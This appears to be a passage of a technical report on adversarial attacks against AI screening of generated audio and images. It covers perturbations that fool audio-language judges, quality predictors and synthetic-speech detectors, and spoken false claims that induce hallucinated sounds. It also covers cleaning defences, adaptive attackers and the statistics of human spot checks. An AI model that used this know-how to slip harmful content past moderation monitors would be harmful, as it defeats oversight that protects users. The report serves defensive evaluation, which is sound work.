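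Voxtral-Small is the better test of transfer. The attack's success rate on it was lowest for the web link, which requires exact characters, and highest for a refusal, which the model can express in many ways. Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks hardly ever worked on another model with the same encoder, so the transfer to Voxtral-Small is notable. However, the two Voxtral models come from the same developer and probably had similar training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families is still weak.

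### Loudspeakers and codecs

Most of these attacks deliver the altered file directly to the model. If the file is played through a loudspeaker instead, the speaker and microphone weaken some pitches, the room adds echoes, and other sounds mix with the recording. Carlini and Wagner assumed that none of this happened, and Dingeto and colleagues list playback, background noise and compression among the conditions they did not test.

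Other groups have made attacks that still work when played aloud. According to Ziv and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2019) attacked speech recognisers this way by combining masking with optimisation over many room acoustics. Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) played background noise through the air to trigger commands in audio-language models or degrade their answers, though with limited control over the exact words. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) rates over-the-air attacks as more dangerous than attacks on files because they can reach a device from a distance.

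An evaluator of generated sound usually reads the file directly, so a perturbation has to survive compression more often than playback through a loudspeaker. Codecs such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that listeners can't hear because other sounds mask them. A perturbation that relies on masking is hidden in the same way, so a codec may remove much of it. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison because earlier research had found that simple filtering could remove such perturbations.

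Codecs try to keep what people can hear, so they are more likely to preserve a change that sounds like an echo. Chen and colleagues filtered and resampled altered clips in a detection test, and suspected from the results that their changes had survived. They did not report how often the attack still worked on the processed clips, and none of the four studies of audio-language models measured attack success after MP3 or similar compression.

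## Screening generated speech and sound under attack

A company can screen generated audio with a transcriber followed by a text filter, an audio-language model as a judge, a predictor of listener ratings, or a detector of synthetic speech. Researchers have misled rating predictors and synthetic-speech detectors directly with small perturbations. The tests of audio judges described here cover only ordinary noise and bias.

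### What each tool can miss

A text filter for speech checks only the transcript, which doesn't record tone. If a man says "nice house you have there" in a menacing voice, the transcript reads as a compliment. The transcript also drops the speaker's identity, so the filter can't distinguish a politician's cloned voice from any other voice, and it may omit a gunshot in the background. *LALM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 benchmark of audio-language models as safety judges of spoken conversations, lists transcription errors as a further problem. An attacker can cause such errors on purpose, and Carlini and Wagner's empty transcripts give a filter no words to check.

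A rating predictor estimates how good a recording sounds, so a clearly spoken threat can score well. A synthetic-speech detector estimates whether a machine produced the voice, regardless of the words. This is very useful to a site that accepts uploads, but of little use to a company that runs a speech generator and already knows where its files came from. An audio-language judge receives the whole recording and could in principle assess words, tone and background together.

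### Audio-language models as judges

These judges are much better at assessing words than voices. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio to compare pairs of recordings. With a plain prompt, its accuracy was 46.0% at telling whether two pronunciations of a word matched and 46.9% at telling which recording was faster. Guessing would give 50%, and human annotators scored 69.5% and 77.8%, respectively. Joining the recordings into one file and adding four worked examples raised the model's accuracy to 66.5% on pronunciation but only 55.3% on speed.

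When it judged what people said, the same model kept between 73% and 93% of its verdicts, depending on the original verdict, even when the researchers added white noise nearly as strong as the speech. This tests ordinary robustness and doesn't show how the judge would perform against an optimised perturbation. None of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues misled was acting as a judge, but a judge built on one of them would probably have the same weakness.

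Some judges are also easy to influence without any optimisation. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six judges and found that they consistently rewarded louder audio. A company can remove that advantage by setting every recording to the same loudness before judging. The order of the recordings matters too. When Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Audio which of two recordings was faster, and presented each pair in both orders, it chose whichever recording came second both times for 49.2% of the pairs.

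They also tried a panel of three judges that decided by majority vote, with one judge each for wording, sound quality and tone. Its ranking of 13 speech systems correlated at 0.91 with people's ranking, compared with 0.85 for a single judge. But all three judges were the same model with different prompts. Although the study did not test this, a perturbation that corrupts the model's encoding of the sound could therefore mislead the whole panel, as with image evaluators that share a vision encoder.

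### Reports of sounds that are not there

An audio-language model can also report something false when the recording contains no hidden perturbation. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put a spoken sentence before ordinary recordings that mentioned a sound the recording did not contain, such as "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance". They then asked models to describe everything they heard, or asked a leading question such as how many times the dog barked. For comparison, they asked direct and leading questions about recordings without the added sentence.

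The table shows how often three models accepted that an absent but plausible sound was present.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-4 audio model | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no false claim spoken | 22% | 64% | 21% |
| Leading question, no false claim spoken | 71% | 91% | 86% |
| Request for a description, false claim spoken | 39% | 96% | 48% |
| Leading question, false claim spoken | 80% | 96% | 96% |

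The leading question caused most of the errors on Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni. The error rate was above 70% without the spoken claim, which added about 10 percentage points. A company can avoid many of these errors by asking whether a recording contains a gunshot before asking when the gunshot occurs. Asking the model to reason step by step is less reliable. On Qwen2.5-Omni, an older model, it raised the error rate for leading questions about unrelated sounds from 69% to 83%.

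Another language model decided which answers counted as errors, and it agreed with people on 92.4% of a sample of 200. The false claim is audible, unlike a hidden perturbation, so a reviewer who plays the recording can tell where the mistake came from. The errors in this study would cause false alarms rather than missed violations. Seth and colleagues did not test whether a spoken claim can make a model ignore a sound, such as whether saying "those are only fireworks" could hide real gunfire.

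### Predictors of listener ratings

There is good evidence that an inaudible change can alter a predicted speech quality rating. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) attacked DNSMOS, which scores recordings from 1 to 5. They tried to lower high scores to 1 and raise low scores to 5, using changes whose peaks were at least 30 dB below those of the original recording. In their published example, the overall score fell from 3.73 to 1.00.

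They then asked 35 people to compare 30 pairs of recordings. In 21 pairs one recording had been altered, and in the other 9 the recordings were identical. No more than 10 people reported a difference in any pair, and one of the two pairs with 10 reports was identical. This is stronger evidence of inaudibility than the spectrograms and automatic measures in most studies of audio-language models.

UTMOS, another predictor, was harder to fool in this way. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, tried to lower its score without making the speech sound worse. In one of the more successful versions of the attack, the UTMOS score fell from 4.30 to 1.36, but the average rating from fourteen listeners also fell, from 4.46 to 3.11 out of 5. The difference from DNSMOS may come from the predictors or from the attacks, since the two teams searched for perturbations in different ways.

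Huang and Toda had more success in the opposite direction, badly degrading clean speech while keeping its UTMOS score high. A high score on degraded speech is the more serious error for a company that uses the score to reject poor recordings. But they did not keep the changes small, so a reviewer who listened would notice the damage.

UTMOS was also the hardest of four predictors to fool in Alavi and Williamson's test of attacks that used only the predictors' scores, where the attack on DNSMOS succeeded on 14% of recordings. But when they used gradients to attack SSL-MOS, with changes of at most 0.002 of full scale, the altered recordings also scored 0.80 points higher on UTMOS. The perturbations may have transferred because both predictors were trained on the same collection of rated speech. A company that used one predictor to check the other could see both scores rise even though the speech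 had not improved.

A single failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Alavi and Williamson trained five score-only attackers that differed only in their random starting points, and their success rates against the same version of SSL-MOS ranged from 0% to 26%.

Retraining a predictor on perturbed recordings has given mixed results. Lin and colleagues cut the error in DNSMOS's scores by more than half, but they tested the new version on perturbations made against the old one. Alavi and Williamson made new perturbations against their retrained predictors. After SSL-MOS was trained on one kind of attack, the gradient attack still succeeded on nearly every recording. Training on three kinds reduced the success rate to 84%, but the predictor's average correlation with human ratings on unfamiliar collections fell from 0.73 to 0.55. It seems to have learned to give lower scores to ordinary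 noisy speech as well as to attacked recordings.

### Synthetic-speech detectors

Detectors look for faint irregularities that speech generators leave, and a perturbation can mask these irregularities. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested three public detectors on 600 synthetic recordings that the detectors had originally caught. White-box attacks that changed the audio by at most 0.005 of full scale made 73% to 94% of the recordings pass as genuine.

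Most such studies report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of synthetic recordings as it wrongly flags of genuine ones. The attack raised this rate from 1.2% to 61.9% for a detector called AASIST. A rate above 50% is worse than guessing and means the detector tends to rate the altered synthetic speech as more genuine than real speech.

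The equal error rate can understate an attack's effect in practice, because researchers choose the threshold after seeing the attacked recordings, while a real service has to set it in advance. For another detector, RawGAT-ST, the rate was only 21.0%, although 73% of the altered recordings passed the threshold set before the attack.

Detectors face other problems besides perturbations added to a finished file. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes how a speech generator can be trained to produce speech that evades detection. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) found that combinations of everyday processing, such as converting a file between formats, could reverse the verdicts of their own company's detector. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that larger detectors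 tended to be more robust to common kinds of audio damage, but it did not test them against adversarial perturbations.

### Cleaning the recording

Kayhan and Yan also compared ways of cleaning a recording before it reaches the detector. Resampling lowers the number of samples per second and then restores it, which discards the highest pitches. Filtering removes chosen ranges of pitch, and quantisation rounds every sample to a coarser scale. Diffusion purification works on the spectrogram the same way it works on pictures.

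The table gives equal error rates under the attack limited to 0.005 of full scale.

| Cleaning | AASIST, attacker unaware | AASIST, adaptive attacker | RawGAT-ST, attacker unaware | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Resampling | 12.8% | 25.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Keeping a middle range of pitches | 8.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Quantisation | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
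| Random noise | 18.8% | 26.7% | 9.9% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion purification | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Kayhan and Yan's method | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

Every method did worse against the adaptive attacker. Quantisation, one of the simplest methods, protected AASIST best against this attacker but gave RawGAT-ST little protection. On the third detector, which was not in the adaptive tests, quantisation helped against two kinds of attack but left an equal error rate of 54% against another. Small differences between methods in the adaptive tests are unreliable because those tests used only 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings.

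### How cleaning erases the evidence

Diffusion purification works better for transcribing speech than for detecting synthetic speech. Transcription depends on the words, which survive even if the diffusion model changes much of the other detail, but a detector relies on that detail. A diffusion model trained only on natural speech may replace a generator's irregularities with features typical of a human voice, making the synthetic recording sound more genuine.

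Kayhan and Yan trained their diffusion model on both natural and synthetic speech to reduce this problem, but strong cleaning still made detection less accurate. In a development test on AASIST, increasing the cleaning strength beyond the best single setting raised the equal error rate on unaltered recordings from 1.9% to 6.3%. It also raised the rate on attacked recordings from 20.8% to 24.4%, presumably because the stronger cleaning removed evidence of synthesis along with the perturbation.

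Their own method tries to reserve the strong setting for suspicious recordings. It first cleans each recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score moves:

score shift = score before light cleaning − score after light cleaning

A higher score means the speech seems more genuine. Light cleaning barely changes the score of an ordinary recording but usually lowers that of a perturbed one. If the score shifts by more than a threshold, the method cleans the recording strongly before giving it to the detector. Otherwise, it gives the detector the original. In the development test, the method had an equal error rate of 2.3% on unaltered recordings and 9.3% on attacked ones.

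An attacker who knows about the method can keep the shift just below the threshold. The method flagged more than 90% of perturbed recordings when the attacker did not know about it, but only about a third when the attacker did. Even that test may overstate the method's robustness, because it used the same gradient shortcut as the test of DiffCAP on images. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer search might make the attack more effective.

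The method is also slow. With AASIST, an unaltered recording took an average of 8.2 seconds on one processor, so 100,000 such recordings would take more than nine days.

Codec re-encoding is much faster, but Kayhan and Yan did not test MP3 or similar formats. The closest method they tried was linear predictive coding, which rebuilds speech from a compact description, as many telephone codecs do. It lowered AASIST's equal error rate only from 61.9% to 48.9%, and to 56.7% against the adaptive attacker. MP3 works differently and might do better, but the *Proteus* results suggest that re-encoding alone could also cause detector errors. A company could avoid some of these conflicts by sending a cleaned copy to the transcriber and the original to the detector.

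### Comparing several transcribers

Another defence is to transcribe the same recording with several models and look for disagreement. If one transcript contains a threat and another a question about the weather, someone may have perturbed the recording. A common measure counts the changes needed to turn one transcript into the other:

disagreement = (words replaced + words omitted + words added) / words in the first transcript

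A high threshold would catch an attack that replaces the whole sentence, but it could miss a smaller change. "I will burn your house down" and "I won't burn your house down" differ in one word out of six, or 17%. Accents, music and overlapping voices can easily cause that much disagreement between transcripts of an unaltered recording. A safer check runs the text filter on every transcript and flags the recording if any contains a violation.

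Chen and colleagues found that perturbations transfer only weakly between families of audio-language models. If the same is true of transcribers, a second transcriber from a different family would often still pick up the threat. Two transcribers that share an encoder would be more likely to fail together, as with image evaluators, and an attacker could target both at once.

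## What human reviewers notice, and what spot checks catch

People who look for a perturbation can often see it, at least at the budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 that are common in attacks on image evaluators. But a reviewer can catch a violation without noticing the perturbation, because the prohibited content, such as a wound, is as visible as before. Someone does have to open the picture, and the simplest way to ensure that this happens for some unflagged pictures is to check them at random.

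### Why a pixel budget is a poor guide to visibility

A budget applies equally to all parts of a picture, but people notice a change more easily in a smooth area such as a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, than in a textured one such as foliage. *GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates this with patches of 3 by 3 pixels changed by 100 brightness levels. The patches are easy to see in a smooth area and hard to find in a textured one.

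*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) estimates how noticeable a change to a pixel is by comparing it with the standard deviation of that pixel and its eight neighbours. If the standard deviation is 2 levels in a patch of sky and 40 in a patch of leaves, a change of 8 levels is four times the existing variation in the sky but only a fifth of it in the leaves.

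Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how large a change to a photograph has to be before people see it (*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*). Forty-two people increased a change step by step until they could just notice it. On a picture of a cat, the median threshold was 35 levels for a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 levels for one of 101 by 101. The threshold also depended on where the change was. For a change to 288 red values, it was 62 levels when they were scattered at random and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

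The pattern also matters when every value in the picture changes. On a picture of a panda, the median threshold was 9.5 levels for a change that reduced contrast everywhere, while the reported total for a one-step gradient attack works out to about 4 levels per value. At a budget of 8/255, most participants would therefore have missed the first change but noticed the second.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel measures of this kind. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

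### What people see at 8/255 and 16/255

Studies disagree widely on how well people detect perturbations at the usual budgets. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to pick out the perturbed images from a set of bird photographs. Participants recognised over 80% of the images with changes of up to 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

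*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower rates for perturbations designed to mislead vision-language models. Participants who knew they were looking for perturbations identified 27.4% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

The test designs may explain part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw each bird in five versions, so they could compare them from memory. Four of the five were perturbed, so anyone who usually answered "perturbed" would have scored well. The attacks also differed, and an attack doesn't have to use its whole budget. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), groups of 11 people voted on whether faces had been digitally altered. At a budget of 16/255, the majority was right 95% of the time when an attack's average change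 was 11.6 levels, and 55% of the time when it was 4.4.

People notice more when they can compare a perturbed copy with the original. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people made this comparison and rated the difference as invisible (1), visible but not annoying (2) or annoying (3). The average rating was above 2.5 at a perturbation size of 16/255 and below 2 at 8/255, though an average slightly below 2 could still mean that most people saw the change.

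Perturbations that have to work on unfamiliar or well-defended models may be easier to see. In a test of attacks designed to transfer between models, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) found that just eight participants judged 91.5% of clean pictures to be originals, but only 19.0% of those altered by its own method. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports visible artefacts when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues similarly saw legible traces in attacks on their robust encoder.

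Most of these participants knew that some pictures contained perturbations. A reviewer looking for gore has no such warning and would probably notice fewer of them.

### Measures that try to match human eyes

Researchers have developed measures of perceptual similarity to replace the pixel budget. SSIM, an older one, compares brightness, contrast and local structure. LPIPS, which comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), runs both pictures through an image classifier and compares the network's internal signals:

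d(v, v + δ) = ‖φ(v + δ) − φ(v)‖

Here φ(v) is the list of signals from all the layers, scaled so that large layers don't dominate. A distance of 0 means the network responds identically to the two pictures.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. People saw two pictures for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same. They called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time. Across about 14,000 answers, the average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference.

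That correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence of whether a person would notice the change in a single picture. Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor a distance based on a network's last hidden layer gave a consistent threshold across different kinds of change. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse a similarity metric's ranking of which of two pictures is closer to a third.

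A good similarity score may not justify calling a perturbation "imperceptible". *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured its perturbations with SSIM and LPIPS and found them comparable to cropping two pixels and resizing the picture. It describes them as "small, but not strictly imperceptible".

Asking people is still the better test of whether a perturbation is imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people on six attacks that don't limit how much they change the pixels. Three alter colours and three use diffusion models. All six failed the study's standard for imperceptibility, which required their pictures to look about as unmodified as real ones, within 0.2 points on the rating scale.

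### Perturbations that sway people slightly

Perturbations made for machines can also influence people a little. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers had optimised the perturbations on ten networks, with a budget of 32/255, which is large enough for the changes to be clearly visible.

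People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down, which suggests that lower image quality was not the only cause. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently for the same 38 people. Without a time limit, people generally still recognised the animal.

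Veerabadran and colleagues then tried smaller changes and gave people unlimited time. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different class, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, even if both showed an omelette. At a budget of 2/255, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. The effect on people was 0.18 in standard units, which researchers usually call small. Over budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people's choices exceeded chance by an estimated 5 to 7 percentage points.

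These choices had no right answer, so a faint hint could influence them. People made few errors when they named what was in a single picture, even with perturbations of 16/255. The experiments therefore don't suggest that a reviewer would mistake an open wound for a harmless portrait. A perturbation might sway a borderline decision, such as whether a red stain is blood or paint, but the researchers did not test such judgements.

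One possible reason for the bias is that perturbations contain faint traces of real shapes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged noise-like perturbations from several networks, and the result showed the outline of a shark.

Researchers dispute how far people and networks agree on more conspicuous adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict a machine's wrong label, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell almost to chance under stricter controls.

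### The pictures nobody opens

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones because human operators could spot the large ones, but this applies only to images an operator sees. If reviewers open only what the evaluator flags, a perturbation of 16/255 that makes the evaluator label an image "safe" is as well hidden as one of 1/255.

A detector can send some of these pictures to a reviewer, but it may share the evaluator's weaknesses. Random checks don't depend on any model's opinion of the picture. If a share p of the unflagged pictures are missed violations, and a reviewer opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

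1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Missed violations among unflagged pictures | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they open. If they recognise only 80%, the 95% in the first row falls to 91%.

A check that finds no violations is also limited evidence. After 300 clean results, the company can be 95% confident only that missed violations make up less than about 1% of unflagged pictures. Among a million unflagged pictures, there could still be nearly 10,000 violations.

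Violations are usually a small share of what a service handles, so p can be low even when the evaluator is poor. In the earlier example of 100,000 pictures with 1,000 violations, an evaluator that missed 10% of the violations left 100 among 94,150 unflagged pictures, or about 0.11%. With 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one missed violation would be about 27%. If an attack doubled the number of misses, that chance would rise only to 47%, so the company could easily overlook the change.

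### Estimating how much gets through

Finding one violation shows that the evaluator fails sometimes, but not how often. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes that platforms estimate this for their reports under the EU's law on online services by sampling visible content and having it labelled. The typical error of such an estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

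With p at 1% and 300 checks, the error is about 0.57 percentage points, more than half of p, the quantity the company wants to measure. Reducing the error to a fifth of p would take about 2,500 checks. If p were 0.01%, the same relative precision would take about 250,000.

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) distinguishes samples taken before moderation, which show what people upload, from samples taken after it, which show what users will see. A company that wants to know what its evaluator misses needs a sample taken after moderation and the number of violations the evaluator caught. In the example, the evaluator caught 900 violations and missed 100, a miss rate of 10%, although only about 0.11% of unflagged pictures are violations.

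To save labelling, a company can check suspicious pictures more often than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform system that uses a model to help choose the sample and a language model to label it, and produces estimates every day. Samples of this kind stay accurate on average if each violation counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

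estimated share = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the total number of pictures, yᵢ is 1 if picture i is a violation and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is its chance of being selected, and the sum runs over the sample.

A perturbation could undermine this method by making a picture look safe to the model that guides the sampling. The picture's chance of being sampled, πᵢ, might then fall to 1 in 10,000, so it would almost never appear in the sample, and would count as 10,000 violations when it did. If the perturbation also misleads the model that labels the sample, checking more pictures will not help, because the company will record the violation as harmless. People therefore have to label at least part of the sample themselves, and some of the pictures they label should be chosen purely at random.

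### What spot checks cannot find

Random checks are nearly useless against an attacker who needs only one picture to get through. If reviewers open 300 of a million unflagged pictures, they have a 0.03% chance of opening that one. Random checks work better against repeated attacks. A company that checks 1% of its unflagged pictures has about a 63% chance of opening at least one of 100 hidden violations. If it does, it can then look at everything else from the same account.

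Concentrating checks on accounts with many past flags can miss accounts with higher flagging rates. In *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026), the 25 accounts with the most flagged replies accounted for 75.56% of all flagged replies in the historical data. Another list of 25 accounts, based on the proportion of each account's replies that were flagged, had a flagging rate about 1.85 times as high as the first list's in data held back for testing. An attacker whose perturbations work would collect few flags and might not appear on either list.

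Spot checks can catch a misled evaluator only if the reviewer examines the original file. If a perturbation makes the evaluator describe a wounded man as a guest at a garden party, a reviewer who reads only the description will find it harmless and approve it. The reviewer has to open the original picture, watch the whole clip instead of the sampled frames, or listen to the recording instead of reading its transcript. This takes longer, so a company with a fixed review budget has to choose between many checks of descriptions and fewer checks of files.
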